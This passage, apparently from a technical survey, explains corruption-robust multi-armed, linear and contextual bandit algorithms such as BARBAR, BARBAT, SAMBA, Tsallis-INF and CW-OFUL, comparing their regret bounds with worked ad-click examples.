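1. The learner plans n(a) = λ/D(a)² pulls of each arm, where λ = 1,024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T). The epoch lasts N rounds, where N is the sum of the planned pulls.
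2. In each round, it draws arm a with probability n(a)/N.
3. At the end, it divides the total reward observed from each arm during the epoch by n(a) to get an average.
4. It subtracts D(a)/16 from each arm's average, to allow for chance, and takes the highest result as its estimate of the best mean.
5. The new D(a) is this estimate minus the arm's average, or 2^−m if that is larger. The learner then discards the epoch's data.

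An arm that looks bad still gets a few pulls in every epoch, and the learner estimates its reward afresh from each epoch's data. The table shows the planned pulls of the two ads over seven epochs, in multiples of λ, ignoring chance fluctuations. The last two columns show the case where an adversary erases every click on A during epoch 5.

| Epoch | A, clean | B, clean | A, attacked | B, attacked |
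|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 256 | 118 | 256 | 118 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 108 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 104 | 4,096 | 176 |

Without corruption, B's pulls per epoch level off near 1/Δ² = 100, while A's quadruple every epoch. After the attack, the learner mistakes B for the better ad and shows it for nearly all of epoch 6. The few pulls of A in epoch 6 return uncorrupted rewards, which are enough to restore the correct order in epoch 7. The attack uses about 187λ of corruption as measured by C∞, and the learner loses about 99λ extra clicks.

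### Why corruption adds to BARBAR's regret instead of multiplying it

Since the learner draws arms at random, an arm with n(a) of the epoch's N planned pulls receives on average a fraction n(a)/N of the epoch's corruption c. Dividing by n(a) gives an error of c/N in the arm's average reward. This error is the same for every arm, however rarely the learner plays it, so the corruption can hide only gaps of up to about c/N.

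An arm whose gap is hidden in this way gets at most about 4N pulls in the next epoch. Each pull loses at most about c/N, so the loss from that arm is on the order of c, and neither the gap nor the length of the epoch matters. Later epochs may be four times longer each time, but the influence of the old error on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch. The extra loss therefore at least halves from one epoch to the next, and its sum stays on the order of c. With K arms, the total over all epochs is on the order of KC∞. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is

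O( K · C∞ + Σₐ (ln T / Δ(a)) · ln((K/δ) ln T) ).

The learner can actually incur the factor K in its regret, as their example shows. One arm always has reward 1 before corruption, and the others always have reward 0. The adversary sets the good arm's rewards to 0 throughout one long epoch, using about C∞ of corruption. All K arms then look equally good, so the learner pulls each of them on the order of C∞ times in the next epoch. The K − 1 zero-reward arms together add regret on the order of (K − 1)C∞.

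For a million rounds and ten arms, the worst-case clean rate √(KT) is about 3,160. If C∞ is at most √(T/K), or about 316, BARBAR's corruption term stays within this rate and does not change the order of the worst-case regret. Gupta and colleagues evaluate the race's bound on the hard instance where every gap is √(K/T), or about 0.0032, and get a bound of order K^1.5 · C∞ · √T. This is already about 31,600 for a single unit of corruption. The bound is vacuous on that instance, because even the worst arm loses only about 0.0032 per round, so no learner's regret can exceed about 3,160.

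These comparisons leave out constants, and BARBAR's are large. With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 12,300. The first epoch takes 123,000 rounds and the second 491,000, and the third would need almost two million. If all nine suboptimal ads have a gap of 0.1, the estimated gaps are still equal at the start of the third epoch, so BARBAR would show all ten ads equally often for the whole million rounds and lose about 90,000 clicks, the same as choosing at random. The theorem describes how regret grows over very long runs, and a site would need a much smaller λ than the one in the proof.

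### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues left open whether an agnostic algorithm could replace KC∞ with C∞, the best possible order by the lower bounds discussed later. They could do it when the learner had extra information. For example, a learner that knows the smallest gap Δ can play the previous epoch's winner 4^m times in epoch m and every other arm λ/Δ² times. If that winner is a wrong arm, the resulting loss is at most a constant times the adversary's corruption in the previous epoch.

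In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) apply a similar idea in an algorithm called BARBAT, which doesn't need to know the gap. In BARBAR, an adversary can make the next epoch up to K times longer by making all arms look alike. BARBAT prevents this by fixing the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ·4^(m−1), where λ grows slowly from epoch to epoch. Each arm gets λ/D(a)² pulls as before, except that the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets all the remaining pulls.

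An epoch in BARBAT is at most 14/3 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does. Corruption c in an epoch of N rounds still hides gaps of up to about c/N, but the next epoch has at most about 5N rounds for all arms together. The total loss is therefore on the order of c instead of Kc. The price is that the favoured arm may be a wrong one in the early epochs, when the averages cannot yet separate arms with small gaps. The expected regret is

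O( C∞ + Σₐ ln T · ln(KT) / Δ(a) + K ln(1/Δ) ln(K/Δ) / Δ ),

where Δ is the smallest positive gap. The last term is the cost of trusting the wrong arm early on, and it does not grow with T. BARBAT needs to know neither C∞ nor T, and it allows several arms to tie for best. The adversary must again be weak. The proof multiplies C∞ by 2,880, so the bound is informative only for long runs with little corruption.

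Hu and Chen present this as the answer to the open question. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024) also present their result as an answer in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*. Their algorithm sorts arms into active and bad, and also works for a single learner. Its regret is O(C∞ + K ln²T / Δ), which treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap. With ten ads, if one has a gap of 0.01 and eight others have gaps of 0.1, K/Δ is 1,000, while the sum of 1/Δ(a) is 180.

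Probably neither paper was the first to achieve a corruption term of O(C∞). Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, list two algorithms from 2021 that already had one, including a variant of BARBAR called CBARBAR. Tsallis-INF, which the next section covers, also achieves this and has only one factor of ln T in its clean term, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes a clean rate plus O(C) as the standard benchmark for corruption-robust bandits.

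### SAMBA

Liu, Wang and Fang analyse SAMBA, which stores only a probability for each arm and does not use epochs. The probabilities start equal, and the arm with the highest probability is the leader. If the learner draws another arm and receives reward r, it raises that arm's probability p by αpr, where α is a fixed step size. If it draws the leader, whose probability is q, it lowers each other arm's probability p by αp²r/q. The leader gets the remaining probability. A corrupted reward affects the learner only through the current probabilities, so its influence fades as uncorrupted rewards come in. Recovering from a corruption of size c takes on the order of c/Δ rounds.

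The regret is O(K ln T/Δ + C∞/Δ), where C∞ counts changes to expected rewards. This saves a factor of ln T compared with BARBAT. The paper calls the result asymptotically optimal, which is true if the gap Δ is constant. With a gap of 0.1, the corruption term is ten times C∞, so for ten arms it is no better than BARBAR's.

SAMBA's guarantee also requires two conditions that the elimination algorithms do not. The best arm must be unique, and α must be below Δ/(μ* − Δ), which the learner cannot compute without knowing the gap Δ. This limit is 0.25 for the ten ads, but it would be about 0.002 with a gap of 0.001. Choosing a very small α to be safe increases the clean regret bound, which is proportional to 1/α.

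The next table gives the bounds for the ten-ad example, where all nine gaps are 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the growth with C∞ is meaningful. No learner can lose more than 100,000 clicks in this example.

| Algorithm | Bound | C∞ = 0 | C∞ = 10 | C∞ = 316 | C∞ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | (1 + KC∞) · Σ 1/Δ(a) | 90 | 9,090 | over 100,000 | over 100,000 |
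| BARBAR | KC∞ + Σ 1/Δ(a) | 90 | 190 | 3,250 | 50,090 |
| BARBAT | C∞ + Σ 1/Δ(a) + K/Δ | 190 | 200 | 506 | 5,190 |
| SAMBA | (K + C∞)/Δ | 100 | 200 | 3,260 | 50,100 |

Simulations do not follow this ordering closely. Liu, Wang and Fang ran several algorithms for 100,000 rounds with a corruption level of 3,000, concentrated in the middle of the run. With ten arms, the average regret was 1,055 for SAMBA, 3,520 for the two-layer race, 3,599 for BARBAR and 6,285 for CBARBAR. With 30 arms, it was 3,534 for SAMBA, 10,696 for BARBAR and 14,644 for CBARBAR. The corruption term in CBARBAR's regret bound has no factor of K, but CBARBAR had higher regret than BARBAR for five of the six numbers of arms they tried.

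These experiments are weak evidence about the worst case, since the corruption followed a fixed schedule and did not react to the learner. They also cannot have used BARBAR with the constants from its proof, because with ten arms and δ = 0.01 the first epoch would have lasted longer than the whole run.

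## One algorithm for stochastic, corrupted and adversarial rewards

The algorithms of the previous section rely on most rewards being random. With enough corruption, their regret bounds exceed the number of rounds, whereas Exp3 keeps its square-root bound whatever the adversary does. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret logarithmic in T on stochastic rewards and of order √(KT) on adversarial ones, without requiring advance information about the reward type. With ten ads, nine gaps of 0.1 and 100 million visitors, the sum of ln T / Δ is about 1,660 and √(KT) is about 31,600, so always preparing for the worst case leads to much more regret when rewards are stochastic.

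In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2021) describe two early strategies for handling both stochastic and adversarial rewards. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) start with a stochastic algorithm, keep testing whether the rewards still look random, and switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm if a test fails. This approach, refined by Auer and Chiang (2016), reaches the optimal rate on stochastic rewards but has an extra logarithmic factor in its regret on adversarial ones and requires knowledge of T. Seldin and Slivkins (2014) start from Exp3 instead and add exploration to estimate the gaps. Their algorithm, EXP3++, keeps Exp3's adversarial guarantee, and its regret on stochastic rewards grows like (ln T)³. Seldin and Lugosi later reduced this to (ln T)².

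Slight corruption causes problems for both algorithms. If a burst of false clicks triggers the first learner's test, the learner switches to adversarial mode permanently, even if every later click is genuine. EXP3++ is more robust, since Seldin and Slivkins proved that its regret is polylogarithmic when the adversary changes at most tΔ/4 of an arm's observations by round t, which on average leaves at least half of each gap. With gaps of 0.1, the adversary can change observations in up to 2.5 per cent of rounds. But the result only covers contamination below a threshold and doesn't give a regret bound that rises gradually with C.

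Auer and Chiang also showed that an algorithm cannot have both optimal pseudo-regret on stochastic rewards and optimal high-probability regret on adversarial ones, so the guarantees below concern pseudo-regret.

### Following a regularised leader

Zimmert and Seldin work with losses, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. The simplest way to use past losses is to follow the leader, which means always playing the arm with the smallest total loss so far. A learner that does this is as easy to mislead as the greedy learner. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) adds a term that favours spreading the probability over several arms. In round t it picks the probabilities w(a) that minimise

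Σₐ w(a) · L(a) − (1/η) · (a measure of spread),

where L(a) is the estimated total loss of arm a and η is the learning rate. The bandit learner does not see every loss, so it uses the same loss estimates as Exp3, which are called importance-weighted. Exp3 is itself an FTRL algorithm whose measure of spread is Shannon entropy, −Σ w(a) ln w(a).

Tsallis-INF uses a different measure, the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2. Up to constants this is the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, which ranges from 1 when one arm has all the probability to √K when all arms have equal shares. ("INF" stands for "implicitly normalised forecaster".) Each round goes as follows:

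1. The learner sets η = 2/√t.
2. It finds the number x, smaller than every L(a), for which the probabilities w(a) = 4 / (η(L(a) − x))² add up to 1.
3. It draws an arm from these probabilities and observes that arm's loss.
4. It divides the loss by the arm's probability and adds the result to L(a). The other totals stay as they are.

Step 2 has no closed-form solution, but Newton's method finds the answer in a few iterations when started from the previous round's x. The algorithm does not require T, the gaps or the corruption level as inputs.

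Suppose ad A has a click rate of 50 per cent and ad B 40 per cent, and the estimated totals differ by exactly their expected amount, 0.1t. The site shows B with probability about 1 in 121 after 10,000 visitors and about 1 in 10,200 after a million. Both figures are close to 1/(Δ²t), where Δ is the gap between the click rates, and this is the rate a good stochastic learner needs. At this rate, a learner that loses Δ each time it plays B has a total loss over T rounds of about ln T / Δ. Playing B more often loses more clicks, and playing it less often leaves too high a chance of mistaking B for the better ad.

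With Tsallis power α, the learner reaches this rate only if the regulariser weights each arm by Δ(a)^(1−2α). The gaps are unknown, so the learner can set these weights only at α = 1/2, where the exponent is zero. The same power was already known to give √(KT) regret on adversarial losses, so the same tuning works in both cases.

Zimmert and Seldin also use a variant with less noisy estimates. For any arm whose probability is at least η², it subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing and adds 1/2 back afterwards. With η = 4/√t, its worst-case pseudo-regret is at most 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16. On stochastic losses with one best arm, it is at most

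Σ (ln T + 3)/Δ(a) + 28K ln T + 1/Δ + √K + 32,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ is the smallest gap. The leading constant is within a factor of 2 of the best possible in the hardest stochastic case. For the ten ads and a million visitors, however, the two bounds are about 7,700 and 5,400, so there is little difference between them. The term 28K ln T alone contributes 3,900, and the difference only becomes large in longer runs.

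### The self-bounding constraint

On stochastic losses, pseudo-regret equals the sum of the gaps of the arms the learner plays. Zimmert and Seldin relax this equality into an inequality, which they call a self-bounding constraint. An environment satisfies it with constant M if, at the end of the run,

regret ≥ Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a) · wₜ(a) − M,

where wₜ(a) is now the expected probability of arm a in round t. Playing inferior arms must cost the learner their gaps, except for a total allowance of M. The allowance is zero for stochastic losses. It is also zero if the click rates of all ads rise and fall together, say between weekdays and weekends, as long as the differences between them stay fixed. Zimmert and Seldin built an environment of this second kind in which Thompson sampling, a popular stochastic algorithm that plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, had almost linear regret.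 Tsallis-INF's regret there was logarithmic.

Stochastic losses changed by a weak adversary satisfy the constraint with M = 2C∞. Before corruption, the learner's expected loss in round t exceeds that of the best arm, a*, by the gap of the arm played. If mₜ is the largest change to any arm in that round, the adversary can lower the learner's expected loss by at most mₜ and raise that of a* by at most mₜ, so the difference shrinks by at most 2mₜ. Summed over the rounds, the learner's corrupted loss therefore exceeds that of a* by at least the sum of the gaps minus 2C∞. Corrupted regret is at least as large as this excess because it is measured against the best arm after corruption, so the constraint holds.

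### Where the square root comes from

Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, start from an upper bound that holds for Tsallis-INF on any losses:

regret ≤ B · Σₜ Σₐ √(wₜ(a)/t) + D,

where a runs over all arms except a*, B is 5/4 and D collects smaller terms of order K ln T. Without any further information, the square roots in one round add up to at most √(K−1), which gives a regret of order √(KT).

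The constraint improves on this because it grows faster. If the learner plays inferior arms more often, the lower bound on regret rises in proportion to the number of plays, while the upper bound rises only with its square root. The two bounds can hold together only if the number of plays is small. To turn this into a formula, take any λ between 0 and 1, write the regret as (1 + λ) times itself minus λ times itself, and apply the upper bound to the first part and the constraint to the second:

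regret ≤ Σₜ Σₐ [ (1 + λ) B √(wₜ(a)/t) − λ Δ(a) wₜ(a) ] + 2λC∞ + (1 + λ)D.

An expression p√w − qw is never larger than p²/(4q). Each bracket is therefore at most B²/(λ Δ(a) t), whatever probability the learner used. Adding these over the rounds replaces 1/t by at most 1 + ln T, so

regret ≤ U/λ + 2λC∞ + 2D, with U = B² Σ (1 + ln T)/Δ(a).

Here U is the clean stochastic rate. If 2C∞ is smaller than U, setting λ = 1 gives regret of at most U + 2C∞ + 2D. For larger C∞, the best choice is λ = √(U/2C∞), which gives a bound of 2√(2UC∞) + 2D. In both cases the regret is of order U + √(UC∞), apart from D. λ appears only in the proof, so the learner does not need to choose it.

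The table gives the published bounds, constants included, for ten ads with nine gaps of 0.1 and 100 million visitors.

| Bound on regret | C∞ = 0 | C∞ = 5,000 | C∞ = 100,000 | C∞ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted regret, Zimmert and Seldin | 7,100 | 14,000 | 44,600 | 129,700 |
| Corrupted regret, Masoudian and Seldin | 6,800 | 13,600 | 35,600 | 89,800 |
| Worst case, any losses | 65,100 | 65,100 | 65,100 | 65,100 |
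| Clean regret (smallest of the above plus 2C∞) | 6,800 | 23,600 | 235,600 | 2,065,100 |

All the bounds apply to the same algorithm, so its regret is at most the smallest of them. The worst-case bound becomes the smallest when the adversary corrupts about one per cent of the total reward range. Picking ads at random would lose nine million clicks.

Masoudian and Seldin improve the corruption term by replacing ln T with roughly ln(KT / (C∞ Σ 1/Δ(a))), which shrinks as corruption grows. This can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √(ln T / ln ln T), when C∞ is almost proportional to T. They also derive the stochastic, corrupted and worst-case bounds from a single optimisation problem, where Zimmert and Seldin used two.

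EXP3++ still has a better regret bound than Tsallis-INF in one case, when the adversary changes a small fixed share of all observations. C∞ then grows in proportion to T, so the bound for Tsallis-INF grows like √T, while the regret of EXP3++ stays polylogarithmic. Zimmert and Seldin tried to prove polylogarithmic regret for Tsallis-INF in this case, but they withdrew an earlier argument as incorrect and left the question open.

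### Square-root and linear dependence on corruption

An adversary with a budget of C∞ can force any learner to lose on the order of C∞ real clicks, so a regret bound that grows only with the square root of C∞ looks impossible at first. Suppose the adversary erases one in five of A's clicks for the first million visitors, so that both ads have a recorded rate of 40 per cent. This uses about 100,000 units of corruption. The learner can't tell the ads apart, so under one of the two possible orderings it shows the worse ad to at least half of these visitors and loses at least 50,000 clicks.

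That loss is clean regret. On the corrupted losses, the two ads were equally good for the first million visitors, so the learner's corrupted regret in that period is zero. The two measures can differ by up to 2C∞, so converting a corrupted-regret bound with a √(UC∞) term into a clean-regret bound can add a term linear in C∞. This term dominates the clean guarantee when corruption is large, as the last row of the table shows. Since √(UC∞) is at most the average of U and C∞, clean regret is still of order U + C∞, the additive form that BARBAT also achieves.

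To keep corrupted regret high, an adversary has to leave some gap for the learner to lose. Ito builds a lower bound from this idea. For the ten ads with gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100,000, the adversary shrinks the best ad's lead to about 0.0032 for the first million rounds, which costs about 97,000. This is the standard hard instance for ten arms and a million rounds, and the learner's regret on it is of order 3,160. In general, for every bandit algorithm there is an environment with gap Δ whose corrupted regret is at least of order

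min{ K/Δ + √(C∞K/Δ), √(KT) }.

The corruption term in this lower bound is smaller than the one in Zimmert and Seldin's upper bound for Tsallis-INF by a factor of √(ln T), which is about 4.3 for 100 million rounds. Ito suspects that the lower bound is loose, and conjectures that Tsallis-INF's bound is the best possible, up to a constant, for learners whose regret grows slowly on every stochastic problem.

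### Ties, and adversaries that see the arm

The derivation assumes a single best arm. The term −λΔ(a)wₜ(a) limits the contribution of each inferior arm, but it is zero for a second arm with gap zero, whose square-root terms could add up to order √T. Zimmert and Seldin made this assumption only about the losses before corruption, and ties did no harm in their experiments. They conjectured that better proofs could avoid the assumption. Ito confirmed this in another 2021 paper, which gives similar bounds that sum only over the arms with a positive gap.

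Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, prove without the assumption that unmodified Tsallis-INF plays each inferior arm in round t with probability of order 1/t on stochastic losses. No faster rate is possible. However, their bound has a factor of K⁴ ln⁴(2K)/Δ⁸, so for ten ads with gaps of 0.1 it exceeds 1 until t passes about 10¹⁴, even before counting constants.

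Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give a shorter proof of the two basic guarantees. It avoids the Fenchel conjugate of the regulariser, which the original proof relies on. Their bounds, 32√((K−1)T) for adversarial losses and 256 Σ (1 + ln T)/Δ(a) for stochastic ones, have large constants that they did not try to reduce. They don't treat corruption, but their main inequality has the form that Masoudian and Seldin start from, with B = 16, so it also implies a bound for corrupted losses.

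None of this protects against a strong adversary. Ito points out that the analysis requires the losses to be independent of the arm drawn, given the probabilities, and a strong adversary breaks this condition. Suppose a site has two ads, A and B, and the adversary erases two in five of A's clicks whenever the site shows A. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary stochastic problem in which A has a click rate of 30 per cent and B 40 per cent. Zimmert and Seldin's theorem for the basic version of Tsallis-INF then implies that over a million visitors the algorithm shows A at most about 7,500 times on average. The corruption is therefore at most about 1,500 as measured by C, yet the site loses about 99,000 real clicks. Measured by C∞, the same attack amounts to 200,000, so the bounds for a weak adversary remain true.

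### Linear bandits and the shape of the action set

In a linear bandit, regret can be much lower than the smallest gap suggests, because playing one action may reveal a lot about the others. The right measure is the information-acquisition complexity c*, the least regret per unit of ln T that a learner must incur to tell every inferior action apart from the best one. Until recently, FTRL algorithms with guarantees for both stochastic and adversarial rewards had a regret of about d ln T / Δ + √(C∞ d ln T / Δ), where d is the number of features and Δ the smallest gap. Only a learner that tests the data and switches strategy came close to c* ln T.

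Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, close this gap for finite sets of K actions. Their algorithm mixes the FTRL probabilities with a cheap exploration plan, which it recomputes from the estimated gaps in every round. An action that already looks clearly worse needs less precise estimates and so gets less exploration. On adversarial losses the regret is of order √(dT ln K). On corrupted stochastic losses, it is of order

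c* · ln K · ln T + √(C∞ d ln K) · Δ^(−129/256),

apart from a term that depends on neither T nor C∞.

The clean term no longer depends on the smallest gap, but the corruption term does, and Zhao and Tan prove that this is unavoidable. They construct linear bandits on a fixed finite set of actions where c* stays bounded while the smallest gap is arbitrarily small. For large enough budgets and horizons, an adversary can force every learner to incur regret of order min{√T, √(C∞/Δ)}. The second term is the worst-case rate over C∞/Δ rounds, which is how long an adversary with budget C∞ can hide a gap of Δ. A problem with low regret on clean data can therefore have high regret under corruption. The exponent in the upper bound is 129/256, slightly above the 1/2 in the lower bound, which makes a difference of about 4 per cent when the gap is 0.0001.

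With infinitely many actions, the shape of the action set also matters. Zhao and Tan call a problem sharp if an action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. If the actions fill a square and the best one is a single corner, the reward falls in proportion to the distance from that corner, so the problem is sharp. On a disc, the reward near the best point falls with the square of the distance. Nearby actions are then almost as good as the best one, so a small amount of corruption can change their order.

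For sharp problems, a second algorithm has logarithmic regret on clean data, and corruption adds a √C∞ ln C∞ term whose coefficient depends on the problem. This guarantee can fail without sharpness. Zhao and Tan give one fixed problem in the plane where every learner's regret is at least of order min{C∞^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)} under some corruption of total size C∞. For T = 10^12 and C∞ = 10^6, this lower bound is 10,000 before constants, whereas √C∞ is 1,000. No learner can therefore guarantee ln T + √C∞ on all linear bandits with infinitely many actions, even if the guarantee covers only corrupted regret. All of these upper bounds for linear bandits also assume a unique best action, an assumption that Ito's work removed for ordinary arms.

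## Linear, contextual and kernelized bandits

In a linear bandit, the learner uses a click on one ad to update its estimates for every ad that shares its features, so a false click corrupts all of those estimates.

The most general version is the linear contextual bandit, where the available actions can change from round to round. Each action is a vector x of d numbers, which may describe the ad and the current visitor together. Its mean reward is xᵀθ*, where θ* is a fixed vector of unknown weights. The benchmark for regret is the best action available in each round, which θ* determines. Elimination and BARBAR depend on playing the same arm many times, but here an action may never appear twice.

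### Ridge regression and the confidence ellipsoid

The standard way to estimate θ* is ridge regression, which picks the θ that minimises

λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ (rᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)²,

where the sum runs over past rounds and the small constant λ keeps the solution stable when there is little data. The solution is

θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ, with Vₜ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The matrix Vₜ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. The learner's uncertainty about an action x is uₜ(x) = √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). If each ad has a single feature that no other ad shares, uₜ is 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the learner has shown the ad. This is the usual confidence radius without the logarithmic factor.

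The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ with (θ − θ̂ₜ)ᵀVₜ(θ − θ̂ₜ) ≤ β². If θ* lies in it, the estimated reward of any action x is off by at most β·uₜ(x). OFUL (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) applies the idea of UCB to this estimate. In each round it plays the action x that maximizes xᵀθ̂ₜ + β·uₜ(x). By the same argument as for UCB, the round's regret is at most 2β·uₜ(xₜ).

The last step is to bound the sum of the uncertainties. Playing an action with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant of Vₜ by 1 + u². The determinant grows at most like a polynomial in T of degree d, so the sum of the u² is at most of order d ln T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the u is then at most about √(dT). On clean data, a radius β of about √d is enough, and multiplying the two gives the benchmark rate d√T.

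### How corruption multiplies OFUL's regret

OFUL with this radius has little protection against corruption. Garcelon and others showed in 2020 that an adversary can make a linear contextual learner choose any target action the adversary picks in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with total corruption that grows only logarithmically with T.

The error of the ridge estimate shows where the damage arises. If the adversary adds cᵢ to the reward in round i and ηᵢ is the random noise, the distance between θ̂ₜ and θ*, measured as in the ellipsoid, is at most

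‖Σᵢ xᵢηᵢ‖ + ‖Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ‖ + √λ‖θ*‖,

where the first two norms are taken with respect to Vₜ⁻¹. The noise term is of order √d, as before. By the triangle inequality, the corruption term is at most Σᵢ |cᵢ|·uₜ(xᵢ). No uncertainty exceeds 1/√λ for feature vectors of length at most 1, so this sum is at most C/√λ.

A learner that knows C can therefore enlarge β to about √d + C and keep θ* in the ellipsoid. Multiplying by the summed uncertainties gives a regret of d√T + C√(dT). Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) take this approach in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, and also weight each observation by the inverse of its noise variance, which lowers the regret when rewards vary little. With variances of order 1, their regret bound is about dC∞√T. For ten features, a million rounds and C∞ = 1,000, the bound is ten million clicks, ten times the most that any learner can lose.

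When ads share no features, the enlarged ellipsoid is much wider than it needs to be. After n plays of an arm, the widened intervals for multi-armed bandits allow for an error of C/n, while the enlarged ellipsoid allows for C/√n, because β multiplies an uncertainty of 1/√n. Over a million plays, these allowances add up to about 14C and 2,000C, respectively. The excess arises because the last step of the bound treats every falsified reward as if it concerned a direction in which the learner had no other data.

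### Weighting observations by their uncertainty

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, fix this by changing the regression and leaving the ellipsoid almost as small as before. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (for "confidence-weighted"), gives each observation a weight w between 0 and 1:

1. The learner computes Vₜ = λI + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ and θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢxᵢrᵢ from the past rounds.
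2. It plays the available action with the highest value of xᵀθ̂ₜ + β·uₜ(x), as in OFUL.
3. It gives the new observation the weight wₜ = min{1, α/uₜ(xₜ)}, where α is a fixed threshold.

An observation gets full weight if the learner was already fairly sure about the action, and a smaller weight the less sure it was. The corruption term then has a short bound:

‖Σᵢ wᵢxᵢcᵢ‖ ≤ Σᵢ |cᵢ|·wᵢ·uₜ(xᵢ)
≤ Σᵢ |cᵢ|·wᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ αC.

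The second line holds because uncertainty about an action never increases as data accumulates and the weight keeps wᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ) at or below α. The weights are at most 1, so the noise term is still of order √d. With α = √d/C, the corruption term is also √d, and a radius β of about 2√d is enough.

Small weights mean slower learning, so the uncertainties have to be added up again. In rounds with full weight, the argument for OFUL still applies, and the uncertainties sum to at most about √(dT). In the other rounds wₜ·uₜ(xₜ) = α, so uₜ(xₜ) = wₜ·uₜ(xₜ)²/α. The determinant argument, applied to the weighted matrix, bounds the sum of wₜ·uₜ(xₜ)² by about d, so these rounds contribute at most about d/α. Altogether,

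regret ≲ β · (√(dT) + d/α) ≈ √d · (√(dT) + √d·C) = d√T + dC.

This bound holds against a strong adversary, has the same order as the clean rate as long as C is at most √T, and is sublinear in T whenever C is. The bound for the enlarged ellipsoid keeps the clean order only for constant C and becomes vacuous once C reaches √T. If C is zero, α is infinite, all weights are 1 and CW-OFUL is the same as OFUL.

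Suppose a site has ten ads without shared features, C is 1,000 and λ is 1. Then α is about 0.003, and the first observation of each ad gets this weight. If the adversary raises that first reward by 1, the ad's estimated click rate rises by about 0.003, compared with 0.5 under ordinary ridge regression. Uncorrupted early clicks also get very little weight, so the learner keeps showing a weaker ad for longer. Leaving out logarithms, the bonus β·u for an ad falls to 0.1 after about 1,000 showings for OFUL on clean data, 39,000 for CW-OFUL and 100 million for the enlarged ellipsoid. If the ad's gap is 0.1, CW-OFUL's 39,000 showings lose 3,900 clicks, or about 4C. The loss per arm from widened intervals in the multi-armed case is of the same order, and the total over d ads is of order dC.

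If the best action beats every other action by at least Δ in every round, CW-OFUL's regret is also at most of order d²/Δ + dC, again up to logarithms. An earlier result by Li and others (2019), which requires a fixed action set, has a bound of d^2.5·C/Δ + d⁶/Δ². With ten features and a gap of 0.1, the terms that don't depend on C are 1,000 for CW-OFUL and 100 million for the earlier result.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert had already proved a regret bound with an additive corruption term for changing contexts, but their algorithm, Robust VOFUL, must maximise over a nonconvex set defined by exponentially many constraints. Its bound of d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞ exceeds 30 million for ten features and a million rounds, even without corruption. In each round, CW-OFUL solves one weighted regression and searches the available actions, which takes the same amount of computation as OFUL.

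*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka, Krause and Scarlett, 2021) analyses a greedy learner that always plays the action with the highest estimated reward. If random variation in the contexts supplies data in every direction, the learner's regret is about (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, where λ₀ measures how much data the least-explored direction gets. The learner does not need to know C. For feature vectors of length at most 1, λ₀ is at most 1/d, so the corruption term is at least dC here too, and it is much larger if the contexts are all alike.

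### Fixed action sets and optimal design

When the same actions are available in every round, the learner can plan its exploration in advance. An optimal design is a probability distribution over the actions that minimizes the largest uncertainty over all actions. Let G be the average of aaᵀ when the learner draws action a from the design. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that the optimal design satisfies aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every action, however many there are. An optimal design needs at most d(d+1)/2 actions. For example, with ten thousand ads and ten features (d = 10), the learner has to explore at most 55 ads.

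After m plays in these proportions, the learner's uncertainty about each action is at most √(d/m). A reward from action a enters the estimate for action b with weight bᵀG⁻¹a/m, which is at most d/m. Corruption of total size C therefore shifts the estimate for any action by at most dC/m.

Robust phased elimination (Bogunovic et al., 2021) runs in phases and uses an experimental design to choose the actions in each one. After each phase, it fits a regression to that phase's data and drops the actions that look clearly worse after allowing for corruption. For K actions and a known corruption budget C, its regret against a strong adversary is of order √(dT ln K) + d^1.5·C. CW-OFUL later reduced the corruption term to dC, but its corruption-free term, d√T, is larger when there are few actions.

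Liu and colleagues improve the elimination approach by making one change that matters a great deal against a weak adversary. The algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues specifies how many times the learner plays each action in a phase and leaves the order open. In the new version, called randomized phased elimination, the learner draws its action from the design afresh in every round. Epoch k has m rounds, where m doubles from one epoch to the next, and proceeds as follows:

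1. The learner computes an optimal design over the surviving actions.
2. In each of the m rounds, it draws an action a from the design and observes the reward r.
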